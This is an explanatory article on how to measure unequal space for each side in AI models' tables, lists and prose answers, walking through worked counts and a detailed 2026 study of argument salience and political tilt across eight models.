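# Unequal space for each side in AI models' lists, tables and summaries

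## What unequal space is and how to count it

Unequal space is a difference in how much of an answer each side gets, whatever the answer concludes. A side is any position, party or option that the answer ought to present. People often ask an AI chatbot to lay out both sides of a question, such as the case for and against a new tax or what each camp argued in a debate. The large language model behind the chatbot may reply with an essay, a bulleted list, a table or a summary. Even if the reply doesn't take a side, it may give one side three times as much space as the other.

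Stance bias is a model's tendency to endorse or favour one side in what it asserts. It is a different failing from unequal space, and a researcher can measure it without looking at length. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) had three models score their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements, ten times per statement, in 112 languages. The balance is average agreement with the pro-Russian set minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian set, on a scale from −100 to 100. It favoured the Ukrainian side in every language, from −70.49 in Ukrainian to −27.31 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. These scores cannot show how the same models would divide a page between the two countries' arguments.

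Researchers have studied that second matter much less. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, point out that earlier tests recorded which viewpoints an answer includes or which stance it takes. An answer can pass both tests, with every fact correct, and still favour one side through how much space it gives each argument, what order it puts them in or how confidently it states them.

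### Neutral conclusions and equal space

Suppose an AI model is asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre. An answer with neither fault, unequal space or a stance, might spend 100 words on the case for a ban and 100 on the case against, then leave the decision to the reader. If the case for the ban takes 150 words and the case against takes 50, the same ending is still neutral, but three quarters of the argument belongs to one side. An answer can also take a stance in equal space, with 100 words for each side followed by "On balance, the city should ban cars." An answer has both faults if it gives 150 words to the case for the ban and 50 to the objections, then recommends the ban.

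A single verdict is weak evidence of stance bias, since the user may have asked for a recommendation and the evidence may support one. Stance bias is a tendency, so it shows only over many answers. Unequal space is easier to establish in one answer because the words can be counted, but it still takes many answers to tell whether it reflects a tendency of the model.

Researchers who study news make a similar distinction. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) defines "evaluative slant", in which an article praises one party and disparages another, separately from "asymmetric source treatment", in which one side gets most of the reasons, quotations and evidence. An article can show the second kind of bias without praising the side it quotes. In the paper's example, an article has eight paragraphs of detailed quotation from one side and a single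 sentence reporting that critics disagreed.

Their experiment also gives a reason to count words rather than ask people how balanced a text feels. They had 354 people and four language models rate news articles for bias, changing the definition of the bias but not its name. Asymmetric source treatment was one of three definitions of "context bias". Switching between these definitions moved the average human rating by up to 0.21 points on a six-point scale, and the models' averages by up to 0.71 to 0.78 points, depending on the model. Even people given the same definition agreed poorly, scoring 0.18 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A rating of "balance" therefore depends a good deal on who gives it and on how the instructions define it.

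Asking the model that wrote the text is no better. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of how important pieces of content were with what the same models kept in their summaries. The ratings matched the summaries only weakly to moderately. What the models kept was highly stable from run to run, but their ratings were inconsistent.

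### Three kinds of media bias

The vocabulary for separating these faults comes from research on election news. D'Alessio and Allen (2000), in *Media bias in presidential elections*, pooled 59 quantitative studies of presidential campaigns since 1948 and sorted the biases those studies measured into three kinds. Gatekeeping bias is a preference for selecting stories from one party or the other. Coverage bias concerns the relative amount of coverage each party receives, which *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) describes as the length of newspaper articles or the time on television. Statement bias concerns how favourable the coverage is. D'Alessio and Allen found no significant bias in newspapers and almost none in newsmagazines. Television network news had small coverage and statement biases, which they judged measurable but probably insubstantial.

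*The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) defines coverage bias broadly, as imbalanced attention to two or more sides of an issue, which need not be parties in an election. With that definition, the scheme applies fairly directly to model answers. Gatekeeping bias becomes a question of inclusion, or whether a side or an argument appears in the answer at all. An answer about the car ban that never mentions disabled drivers has an inclusion problem, however long its other objections are. Coverage bias becomes unequal space. Statement bias is closest to stance bias, but the fit is loose, because a passage can be worded warmly or coldly without endorsing anything. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both stance and wording in eleven openly available models, scoring the substance of what a model wrote separately from how positive or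 negative its wording was.

In news coverage, unequal space and biased wording don't always occur together. De Smedt (2013), in *Modeling Creativity*, compared each party's share of more than 68,000 online articles about Flemish politics from 2011 with its share of the vote. The regional paper Het Belang van Limburg had the largest coverage bias by this measure, 37.43%, and the online news channel De Redactie had the smallest, 16.16%. Yet De Redactie was one of the two outlets where De Smedt found statement bias most pronounced. Parry-Jones (2026), in *Does Welsh Media Need a Review?*, found 8,346 mentions of the party Plaid Cymru and 7,237 of Reform UK in news articles on the site Nation.Cymru from 2022 to 2026, a split of 54% to 46%. Biased wording aimed at the party appeared in 7.5% of the Plaid Cymru mentions and 15.5% of the Reform UK mentions. Mentions are only a rough measure of space,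 but they suggest that the two parties got similar amounts of it despite the large difference in wording.

Two problems in measuring news bias are less serious for model answers. The first is that omissions are hard to track. De Smedt thought gatekeeping bias infeasible to measure because there is no record of the stories editors rejected. With a language model, a researcher can list the main arguments beforehand and check which ones appear, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did. The second problem is the lack of a baseline. Parry-Jones left coverage bias aside because it is hard to measure with one outlet. Plaid Cymru had more mentions in the raw counts, for example, but that may be because it made more news. When a user asks for both sides of a question, an even split is an obvious point of comparison, though not necessarily the right target. De Smedt's baseline was vote share, and by that standard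 equal coverage of a large and a small party would be biased.

### Counting one answer

Suppose that a user asks for a table of arguments about the car ban and receives this invented reply.

| For the ban | Against the ban |
|---|---|
| Cleaner air: exhaust fumes raise the risk of asthma and heart disease, and closing streets to cars lowers the amount that residents, shop workers and schoolchildren breathe in on an ordinary day. | Lost trade: some shops depend on customers who arrive by car. |
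| Safer streets: with no cars turning or parking, people on foot and on bicycles face fewer collisions, and parents can let older children walk to school or the library alone. | Harder access: some disabled and elderly people cannot manage without a car. |
| More room: parking spaces and traffic lanes take up land that a city could use for trees, benches, market stalls and café tables, all of which draw visitors into the centre. | Displaced traffic: drivers may take other routes and clog the surrounding districts instead. |
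| Faster buses: without private cars in the way, buses and trams keep to their timetables, so a trip into the centre becomes quicker for most daily passengers. | Costly deliveries: firms must unload at the edge and carry goods in. |

Each column has four items, so the two sides are equal by item count. But the left column, for the ban, has 120 words, and the right column, against it, has 48. A side's word share is its word count divided by the total for all sides, so the word share is 120/168, or 71%, for the ban and 29% against it.

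It is often handier to have one number that is zero when the sides are equal. Write F for the words in favour and A for the words against. The signed difference is

(F − A) / (F + A) = (120 − 48) / 168 = 0.43.

The signed difference runs from +1, when every word favours the ban, to −1, when every word opposes it. The absolute difference drops the sign, so it shows how lopsided an answer is but not which side got more words. With two sides, the signed difference is twice the share of words favouring the ban, minus one. Half the absolute difference is the fraction of words that would have to move from the longer column to the shorter one to make them equal. Here that is 36 of the 168 words, which would leave 84 on each side.

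The imbalance in the table comes entirely from the length of the items, which average 30 words on the left and 12 on the right. The ratio of words between two sides equals the ratio of items multiplied by the ratio of words per item. For the table, that is 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. The two factors can cancel out. A bulleted list on the same question might have six reasons for the ban at 14 words each and three against it at 28 words each. Both sides would get 84 words, and the ratio would be 2 × 0.5 = 1.

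| Measure | Table | Bulleted list |
|---|---|---|
| Items, for and against | 4 and 4 | 6 and 3 |
| Words, for and against | 120 and 48 | 84 and 84 |
| Word share | 71% and 29% | 50% and 50% |
| Signed difference in items | 0 | 0.33 |
| Signed difference in words | 0.43 | 0 |
| Words per item | 30 and 12 | 14 and 28 |

The table is balanced in items but lopsided in words, and the list is the reverse. Both counts are needed, because the number of items shows how many reasons a side is given and the words per item show how much each reason is explained. Item counts in a table tend to be equal because a row with one empty half looks like a mistake. The item count is therefore least informative in tables, where it is easiest to take.

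### What complicates the count

Empty cells complicate the count. If the entry on deliveries is replaced with a dash, the table still has four cells on each side, but only three of those against the ban contain an argument. The words against fall to 36, the share for the ban rises to 77% and the signed difference rises to 0.54. The objections still average 12 words per item if only filled cells are counted, but 9 if all cells are, so a report of the average has to give its denominator. A cell that reads "no clear drawback" is worse, because it adds words to one side's column while conceding the row to the other side. Row headings cause a related problem when a table compares options by criteria. Four rows on air, safety, street space and buses would suit supporters of a ban, and the objectors would have to fill cells about matters they never raised. The choice of rows is then a question of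 inclusion, which counting words in the cells can't settle.

Word share, as defined above, leaves out text outside the columns because that text belongs to neither side. A study that divides by the length of the whole answer will get smaller numbers from the same text, so its figures are not comparable with word shares. For example, adding 52 words of introduction and closing remarks to the table would bring the answer to 220 words, and the two sides would have 55% and 22% of it. The gap between them would shrink from 0.43 to 0.33 with no change to the table.

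Some sentences serve both sides at once. In "A ban would clean the air but cost some shops their customers," three words make the case for a ban and five the case against, while "a ban would" belongs to both. One workable rule splits shared words evenly, which gives 4.5 words to one side and 6.5 to the other, with "but" left over. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan use a rule of this kind to divide words between arguments. A sentence such as "Shopkeepers fear for their trade, but sales usually recover" is harder to count. The first half states an objection only so that the second half can answer it, yet a plain count would give the objectors five or six words that do little to support their case. An answer could even favor one side while spending most of its length rejecting the other side's arguments. Counting once with the rejected arguments and once without them, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also do,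 at least shows how much they change the result.

The count does not measure order. Swapping the table's two columns, or moving the list's three objections to the top, changes no total. An argument may also come first and still get only a line, so Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan record which side supplies the first argument and report it separately from the space each side gets.

Word share also doesn't measure how confident the wording is. In the invented table, two of the four objections apply only to "some" shops or people and a third only says what drivers "may" do, while the main claims in the other column are stated without qualification. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found a similar pattern in eleven models writing on fourteen topics. On a five-point scale, the models hedged the con side an average of 0.43 points more than the pro side (the match with the table's 0.43 is a coincidence). The gap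 ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 across the sixteen languages tested. Two sides with equal word counts could still differ this much in hedging, which is a reason to report hedging separately from word share.

### From one answer to many

A single table proves little about the model that wrote it, but averaging over many answers can also mislead. Suppose one answer has a signed difference of +0.4 and another has −0.4. The signed average is zero, but the average absolute difference is 0.4, because in each answer one side or the other had 70% of the words. The signed average measures whether a model leans in one direction overall, while the absolute average measures how lopsided a typical answer is.

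Media research has met the same problem. Puglisi and Snyder (2015), in *Balanced US Press*, found that American newspapers were to the left of the median voter in their state on many social issues and to the right on many economic ones, so an average over all issues looks moderate and hides both leanings. Weikert (2013) noted that coverage of a campaign may be balanced throughout, or may look balanced only when its ups and downs over time are added together.

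For language models, the order of averaging matters. If +0.4 and −0.4 come from two runs of the same question, the model is erratic on that question. If they come from two different questions, and each result repeats from run to run, the model has a steady lean whose direction depends on the topic. To tell these cases apart, a study can average the signed differences within each question and then take absolute values. The erratic model then scores 0, and the topic-dependent one scores 0.4. A signed average over topics also needs a common direction. "For" a car ban and "for" the death penalty don't share one, so a study must first decide what a plus sign means, for instance more space for the left-wing side of each topic.

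Pooling the words of all answers before dividing can reverse the result. For example, if one answer has 400 words for and 200 against, and another has 20 for and 60 against, their signed differences are +0.33 and −0.50, which average to −0.08. The pooled figure is (420 − 260)/680, or +0.24. Neither calculation is an error, but pooling gives longer answers more weight, while averaging weights all answers equally.

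In practice, the average absolute difference never falls to zero, even when a model has no lean. If such a model's answers scatter around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average absolute difference will still be about 0.16 (the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/π) ≈ 0.8). A reported absolute difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it ordinary scatter would produce.

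Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question brings a different answer each time. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan put every question to every model five times at each length setting. For Qwen3.7-Plus on economic topics, 55.1% of answers opened with a left-wing argument, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points between runs. A single run could easily have shown no lean, or a lean the other way. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of five has a standard error of about 0.09 and the average of twenty about 0.045. A signed difference of 0.1 on one question is therefore hard to tell from chance with five answers but fairly secure with twenty. Repeating one question doesn't show how a model answers others, so a study of a model's general habits also needs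 many topics.

### Asking the question in both directions

Even a large and stable difference has two possible explanations. A model that gives 71% of its words to the car ban may favour the ban. Or it may favour whatever the question proposes or names first, in which case it would have given 71% to keeping the cars if the user had asked about that instead.

Several studies give reason to suspect this, though they measure verdicts and choices, not space. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared model and human essays on debates with clear support and oppose sides. The models supported the proposition as worded in 56.1% of essays and opposed it in 34.5%, compared with 49.7% and 43.1% for the human writers. The models may tend to agree with the question, or they may favour the particular things those questions proposed, and the percentages alone don't show which. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large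 Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), the older model GPT-4 judged who had won a set of debates. Swapping the labels "Pro" and "Con" without changing the debates themselves turned 581 verdicts from a con win into a pro win and only 6 the other way. *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models choosing from a list favoured early items, though the strength of this bias varied a good deal between models.

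The remedy is to ask the question in both orders and measure the difference in the same direction each time. Let s be the lean towards the ban and p the effect of being named first. If the two simply add up, the signed difference is s + p when the question names the ban first and s − p when the ban comes second. Half the sum of the two results is then s, and half their difference is p. For example, if the first version gives 0.43 and the second gives 0.13, s is 0.28 and p is 0.15. If the second version had given −0.43, s would be zero and the whole difference would be due to order. Adding the two effects is a simplification that breaks down near the ends of the scale, because no side can have more than all the words.

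"Asking both ways" can mean reversing the order of the options or changing which side counts as a yes. "Should the city ban cars or keep them?" and "Should the city keep cars or ban them?" differ only in order. "Should the city ban cars?" and "Should the city go on admitting cars?" reverse the meaning of a yes. A careful test varies both. *MillStone* (2025), a study of models' openness to persuasion on social issues, put the position in favour first in some question templates and the position against first in others. A careful test of tables also varies which side the user assigns to the left-hand column.

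### Tables and lists in published research

As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure how tables or bulleted lists in particular divide their space between sides. *LTEM* (2026) scores the accuracy of tables that models generate in different formats. *Format as a Prior* (2025) examines tables that models read. In one of its tests, models received two tables with different amounts of information. In the widest comparison, a small Llama model followed the richer table 769 times and the sparser one 611 times. This hints that another model reading a table may give extra weight to the fuller column, but the test did not measure how models fill the columns they write.

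The closest thing to a study of lists is *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), which asked models for a fixed number of arguments on a question, such as 5 or 20, in order of preference and starting with the side they agreed with. These instructions make the order favor one side by design, and the paper scores the values that the arguments express rather than the space each side gets. Repeating the study without asking for a preferred order, and counting the items and words for each side, would come close to filling this gap.

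The evidence covers prose better than tables. The prompt that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used calls the answer an essay, so their word counts describe continuous text. Applying them to a table like the one on the car ban is an inference, and a shaky one where the grid fixes the number of items, so that only their length can vary.

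## A study that counts the words given to each argument

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the most detailed count of this kind in November 2026. They asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, legalise cannabis or subsidise journalism. Another model checked each answer against a fixed list of arguments and sorted its words by the argument they served. The researchers call the way an answer distributes emphasis among its arguments "argument salience". Every model gave more space to libertarian than to authoritarian arguments on social questions, and more to left-wing than to right-wing arguments on economic ones. The social finding is fairly secure, but the economic one rests on nine questions, whose wording may account for part of it.

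### Collecting the answers

The researchers turned each topic from a statement, such as "We should abolish capital punishment," into a question. The instructions asked for writing at a ninth-grade level, without a title or the first person, but did not ask for both sides. A model could follow them by arguing for one answer, so the study measures what models do by default, not how well they follow a request for balance.

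Five versions of the prompt set a limit of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, and a sixth set no limit. Each model received every question five times in each version, which makes 28 × 6 × 8 × 5 = 6,720 requests. Google's Gemma 4 31B refused to discuss legalising prostitution in all six versions, and both it and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused most requests about choosing a baby's sex. These 75 refusals left 6,645 answers.

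Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4 are closed models. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have weights that anyone can download. The researchers collected the answers in July and August 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results don't describe only the newest models.

The models treated a word limit partly as a target. With no limit, average answer length ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. With a limit of 1,000 words, every model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much, though none averaged as many as 1,000. Because this limit lengthened answers, the researchers excluded it from their analysis of what models omit when space is short.

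### Where the list of arguments comes from

The list consists of key points, which are short statements that each give one main argument on a topic. It comes from ArgKP, a dataset that Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues at IBM Research introduced in *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020). A professional debater wrote up to seven key points for each side of 28 topics, with ten minutes per side to think of possible points. The debater had to choose the ones most likely to occur to ordinary people, and did not see the 7,000 arguments that the team had sampled from crowd workers.

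Annotators then matched the crowd's arguments to the key points. At least 60% of annotators agreed on a match for 72.5% of the arguments. They disagreed about another 22.8%, and 4.7% matched none of the key points. The debater had written 378 key points, but the team dropped 135 that had fewer than three matching arguments. That left 243, of which 127 support their topic's statement and 116 oppose it.

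The list therefore holds arguments that a debater expected and that several members of the public made. It is a reasonable test of whether an answer includes the common arguments, but a poor test of whether it includes those a specialist would consider decisive, if few crowd workers thought of them. The list also has few arguments on some topics, such as abolishing nuclear weapons, which has two key points in favour and one against.

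Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan count every key point once, however often the crowd used it. Their key points on banning homeschooling include four for a ban and six against. The argument that mainstream schools are essential for social skills matched 61 of the crowd's arguments, while the argument that parents can pay a child more attention matched 7. An answer that gave every key point the same number of words would give 40% of them to the case for a ban. An answer that divided its words in proportion to the crowd's matches, 105 for a ban and 115 against, would give that case 48%. Either share could serve as the neutral point, so the choice moves it by eight percentage points on this topic.

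*Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (2026) criticises how such lists are made. In ArgKP and its later version, ArgKP21, annotators matched arguments one at a time to existing key points, instead of first grouping the arguments and then describing each group. This procedure doesn't ensure that the key points are equally distinct. On subsidising vocational education, for example, one opposing key point is that the subsidy is expensive and another is that it diverts money from worthier causes. An answer that objects to the cost once may get credit for one key point or two. This risk affects counts of key points more than word counts, because splitting an argument in two doesn't change how many words a side has.

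### Which arguments appear

First, a grader model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, checks whether each answer includes each key point on its topic. The verdict is YES if the answer expresses the key point as a claim of its own, even briefly, DISMISSED if the answer mentions it only to counter it, and NO if it doesn't appear.

The instructions to the grader model include worked examples. In one, an answer defends school uniforms, grants that some people think they limit self-expression, and immediately replies that pupils can express themselves through art or sport. The key point about self-expression is therefore graded DISMISSED. An objection that the answer states but doesn't rebut gets a YES, even if the answer sides against it. A key point gets a NO if the answer only touches on the same subject, as when an answer complains that nobody can inspect homeschools and the key point is that parents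 are unqualified to teach.

An answer asserts a key point if the verdict is YES, and raises it if the verdict is YES or DISMISSED. "Coverage" in this study is the share of a topic's key points that an answer asserts, averaged over runs and topics. It rises with length, but even with the 1,000-word limit the best model reached only 58.4%. Among answers of up to 100 words, the models' averages were between 25% and 33%. Benchmarks that count how many viewpoints appear measure roughly the same thing, and they don't show which points a model leaves out.

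### Which arguments survive shortening

To see which arguments a model puts first, the researchers made it write less. They adapted the idea from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, which had models summarise the same document at several lengths and treated whatever survived in the shorter summaries as more important to the model. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan applied it to answers limited to 50, 100, 150 and 200 words, and sorted every key point into one of four tiers for each model:

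- **Core:** the model asserts it in at least half of its runs at every one of the four lengths.
- **Contextual:** it reaches half at some lengths but not at others.
- **Marginal:** it appears at least once but never reaches half.
- **Absent:** the model never asserts it.

With five runs, "at least half" means at least three. Suppose the number of a model's answers stating that executions cannot be undone goes from 3 to 4, 5 and 5 as the limit rises from 50 to 200 words. That key point is Core. With counts of 0, 2, 3 and 5 it would be Contextual, and with 0, 1, 2 and 2 it would be Marginal.

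Between 13.4% and 22.2% of key points were Core, depending on the model, or about one or two of the nine key points on a typical topic. Between a quarter and just over a third were Absent.

The researchers warn against reading a small core as a sign that a model is selective. Models whose selection varied more from run to run had fewer Core key points, with a rank correlation of −0.85 across the eight models. An inconsistent model may have a small core because it does not pick the same points at all four lengths. The ranking of models by core size stays much the same if the threshold drops to two runs out of five (a correlation of 0.92 with the original ranking), but changes a lot if it rises to four (0.40).

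The tiers are moderately stable. The researchers redrew the five runs at random, allowing repeats, and assigned the tiers again. On average, a key point kept its original tier 84% of the time. This figure slightly overstates the stability, because a key point that appears in none of the five answers stays Absent in every redraw. Without the Absent tier, agreement falls to about 77%, and for Marginal key points alone it is 62%.

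A Core argument is one that the model reliably includes, though people might not call it central. In the study of summaries that the method comes from, the content models kept matched human ratings of importance only weakly to moderately.

### Counting the words

The third measure, which the researchers call elaboration, is the closest to word share. The grader model first labels each sentence as argument, editorial or structural. An argument sentence gives a consideration for or against. An editorial sentence commits the answer to a position, including a compromise. A structural sentence introduces or links material, or leaves the question undecided, as in "there is no easy answer." A sentence that does more than one of these things counts as editorial if it commits to a position. If it doesn't, but contains an argument, it counts as argument.

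Argument made up a similar share of each model's words, from 63.0% to 69.3%, but the models used the rest differently. Editorial sentences accounted for 23.0% of Qwen3.7-Plus's words and 22.6% of Kimi K3's, but only 10.2% of Grok 4's.

Next, the grader model assigns a role to every word in the argument sentences. Some words express one key point, while others, usually the subject of a clause, belong to several. In "uniforms reduce bullying and improve focus," the word "uniforms" belongs to both arguments. Other words express an argument that isn't on the list. The remaining roles are for hedges such as "might," markers of importance such as "most importantly," and connecting words.

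The number of words devoted to a key point *a*, its substance size, is then

S(a) = dist(a) + Σ len(s) / owns(s).

Here dist(a) is the number of words that serve only that key point. The sum runs over every shared span *s* that helps express it, len(s) is the length of the span in words, and owns(s) is the number of key points that share it. Dividing by the length of the answer, W, gives the key point's share of the whole answer:

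λ(a) = S(a) / W.

For example, suppose 24 words of a 200-word answer serve only the argument that executions cannot be undone, and another 10 words serve both that argument and one other. Then S = 24 + 10/2 = 29, and λ = 29/200 = 0.145.

The λ values for one side's key points add up to that side's fraction of the whole answer. Dividing that sum by the total for both sides gives the side's word share. If the arguments for abolition add up to 0.36 and those against to 0.24, the word shares are 60% and 40%, and the signed difference between them is 0.2.

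Individual arguments got little space, and their share shrank as answers grew longer. At the 50-word limit, the average λ was between 0.12 and 0.20, depending on the model, or five to nine words of a 45-word answer. At the 1,000-word limit, it fell to between 0.04 and 0.06, or 24 to 36 words of a 600-word answer.

The formula doesn't count editorial sentences. For example, the grader model tags no words in a closing line that repeats the benefits of uniforms and recommends keeping them, so the line adds nothing to either side's total. If conclusions tend to back the side that already has more space, elaboration understates the imbalance, most of all for Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3, which put over a fifth of their words in editorial sentences.

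### The political lean and its baseline

The researchers placed the 28 topics on two political axes to give them a common direction. The social axis runs from libertarian, which favours individual freedom, to authoritarian, which favours order, tradition and authority over conduct. The economic axis runs from left, which favours a larger role for the state, to right, which favours markets and private ownership. Nineteen topics are on the social axis and nine are on the economic axis, including two that are on both. Two other topics are on neither.

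Each model gets a tilt for each measure and axis. The tilt is positive if the model favours the libertarian or left-wing key points. The paper describes it as an average in which key points on one pole count as positive and those on the other as negative, but the published values are too large for a plain average. GPT-4o's economic tilt in elaboration is 0.436, yet no model's average λ was above 0.20 at any length. The values make sense if the tilt is the difference between the poles divided by their total, which is the signed difference again. On that reading, GPT-4o gave left-wing arguments roughly 72% of the words that went to either pole.

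A model that treated all key points alike would still average 0.040 on the social axis and 0.063 on the economic axis across topics, because the list has 89 libertarian key points to 83 authoritarian ones and 41 left-wing to 36 right-wing. Only the part of a tilt above those baselines can come from the model.

| Model | Social: coverage | Social: priority | Social: elaboration | Economic: coverage | Economic: priority | Economic: elaboration |
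|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.287 | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.138 | 0.118 | 0.254 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.485 | 0.362 | 0.215 | 0.165 | 0.179 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4o | 0.430 | 0.345 | 0.316 | 0.225 | 0.220 | 0.436 |
| Grok 4 | 0.385 | 0.301 | 0.225 | 0.015 | 0.089 | 0.161 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.352 | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.242 | 0.222 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.429 | 0.291 | 0.294 | 0.230 | 0.237 | 0.341 |
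| Kimi K3 | 0.381 | 0.312 | 0.201 | 0.244 | 0.209 | 0.317 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.374 | 0.314 | 0.238 | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.265 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Baseline | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

In the priority column, a key point scores 3 if it is Core, 2 if Contextual, 1 if Marginal and 0 if Absent. With three other sets of weights, every tilt stayed positive and the order of the models hardly changed.

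All but one of the 48 tilts are above the baseline. Grok 4's economic coverage tilt, 0.015, is below it, slightly to the right of a model that treated all key points alike. Grok 4's economic priority tilt, 0.089, is also close to the baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.033 under resampling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the smallest social tilt on all three measures, but its economic elaboration tilt is well above the baseline.

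The social lean is larger than the economic one in coverage and priority, but smaller in elaboration. Two earlier questionnaire studies had placed models in the same libertarian-left quarter of the political map, and one, by Feng and colleagues in 2023, had also found a stronger social than economic lean. It isn't clear that the reversal in elaboration reflects a real difference between choosing arguments and developing them. The coverage and priority results come from answers with limits of 50 to 200 words, while the elaboration results come from answers with limits of 150 words or more, or no limit. Longer answers might lean differently on economic questions whichever measure is used.

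The paper's error ranges cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same questions. For an axis with nine topics, the choice of topics is probably a larger source of uncertainty.

### Words about a side and words for it

When an answer raises an argument only to rebut it, those words still count towards elaboration for the side the argument supports. In the sentence about uniforms and self-expression, the words about limiting expression count for the case against uniforms. The reply, that children can express themselves by other means, is also a key point on the list, so its words count for the case for uniforms. The sentence therefore looks fairly even by word count, though it supports only one side.

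The researchers therefore compute the split between the two sides for all the key points an answer raises, then again for only those it asserts. The change from the first split to the second is the assertion asymmetry. Suppose an answer has 60 words on arguments for keeping uniforms and 60 on arguments for dropping them, but 40 of the words on dropping them belong to key points that it raises only to dismiss. The first split is zero. The second is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5 in favour of uniforms, so the assertion asymmetry is also 0.5.

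On social topics, the second count moved the split towards the libertarian side for all eight models, by 0.07 on average and by up to 0.100 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Authoritarian arguments were therefore more likely than libertarian ones to appear only to be rebutted. On economic topics, the average shift was 0.03 to the left, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 moved slightly to the right. Claude's shift (−0.007) was much smaller than its variation between runs (0.061).

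Dismissals account for only a small part of the imbalance, so an auditor who counted dismissed arguments along with asserted ones would still have found most of it. Averaged over the eight models, the split on social topics was 0.22 when every raised argument was counted, with about 61% of the words going to the libertarian side. Counting only asserted arguments raised the split to 0.29 and the libertarian share to about 65%. On economic topics, the same change raised the left-wing share from about 63% to 64%.

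The method treats dismissal as all or nothing. The second count excludes any argument that the answer rebuts, but includes at full length any that it only weakens with a "perhaps" or a "some argue". The grader model tags such hedges, but the formula does not use those tags. If an answer hedged one side more than the other, neither count would show the difference.

### Which argument comes first

The models opened with a libertarian argument in 62.5% of answers on social topics and with a left-wing argument in 57.3% of answers on economic ones. GPT-4o had the highest figures for both, at 67.6% and 61.1%. The lowest were 55.1% for Gemma 4 31B on social topics and 52.3% for Grok 4 on economic ones.

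Models sometimes opened with an argument in order to rebut it. They dismissed 9.6% of the authoritarian arguments they opened with, but 2.0% of the libertarian ones. The figures were 5.4% for right-wing openings and 2.4% for left-wing ones. Counting only openings that the answer asserts would therefore widen the gap on both axes.

The researchers compare these percentages with 50%. A slightly higher baseline would be fairer, because a model that opened with a key point picked at random from the list would start on the libertarian side 52% of the time and on the left-wing side 53%. Against that baseline, Grok 4's openings show no left-wing lean.

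### Could the wording of the questions explain it?

The study asked each question in one direction only, so a habit of favouring whatever a question proposes could be mistaken for a political lean. *Clash of Languages* found some evidence of such a habit. When its grading rubric flagged an imbalance between the two sides, the imbalance favoured the pro side 11.5 times as often as the con side, and the direction was the same in all eleven models. However, three topics accounted for most of the asymmetry, so it may reflect those topics more than a general tendency to favour the proposal.

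The topics in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study partly help distinguish a political lean from a habit of favouring the proposal. On the social axis, the supporting side is libertarian for ten topics and authoritarian for nine, so the effects of such a habit would nearly cancel out. On the economic axis, the supporting side is left-wing for six topics and right-wing for only three, so the habit would look like a lean to the left.

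For a rough estimate, suppose that a habit of giving the supporting side more space adds the same amount, p, to that side's signed difference on every topic. It would then add (6 − 3)/9, or a third, of p to the economic tilt and only a nineteenth of p to the social one. In economic coverage and priority, the average tilt is about 0.12 above the baseline. For the habit to explain all of that, p would have to be about 0.35, which means giving the supporting side two thirds of the space when there is no political lean. That is a strong habit but not an absurd one. In elaboration, the excess is about 0.25, so p would have to be 0.75, which means giving the supporting side seven eighths of the words. It is hard to believe that answers are generally that lopsided, so some of the economic lean in word counts is probably real.

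The order of arguments on economic topics is weaker evidence, because many writers begin with the case for a proposal. A model with no political leaning that did so in 72% of its answers would open with a left-wing argument 57.3% of the time, exactly the study's average. That habit does not explain the order on social topics, where even a model that always began with the supporting side would open with a libertarian argument in only 52.6% of answers, ten points below the observed figure.

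Adding a reversed version of each of the nine economic topics (such as "Should we keep intellectual property rights?") would settle the matter with modest effort, since the researchers have released their code and prompts.

### How reliable is the grader model?

All these numbers depend on judgements made by Claude Haiku 4.5, which two people checked on 200 items for each of its three tasks. Agreement was measured with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the verdicts on key points, the model's kappa was 0.90 with one person and 0.89 with the other, compared with 0.85 between the two people. For sentence labels, it was 0.79 and 0.84, compared with 0.80 between the people.

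Agreement was good overall but weakest where the question of "about" or "for" arises. When the grader model said DISMISSED, the two people agreed with it 80% and 82% of the time, compared with at least 93% for YES and 97% for NO. They also disagreed with each other most often on those items, so the category itself seems hard to judge. Grading errors could create a gap like the one between 9.6% and 2.0% if they fell mostly on one side, but errors that fell equally on both sides would not do so by themselves. The published agreement figures don't show which happened, because they are broken down by verdict and not by political side.

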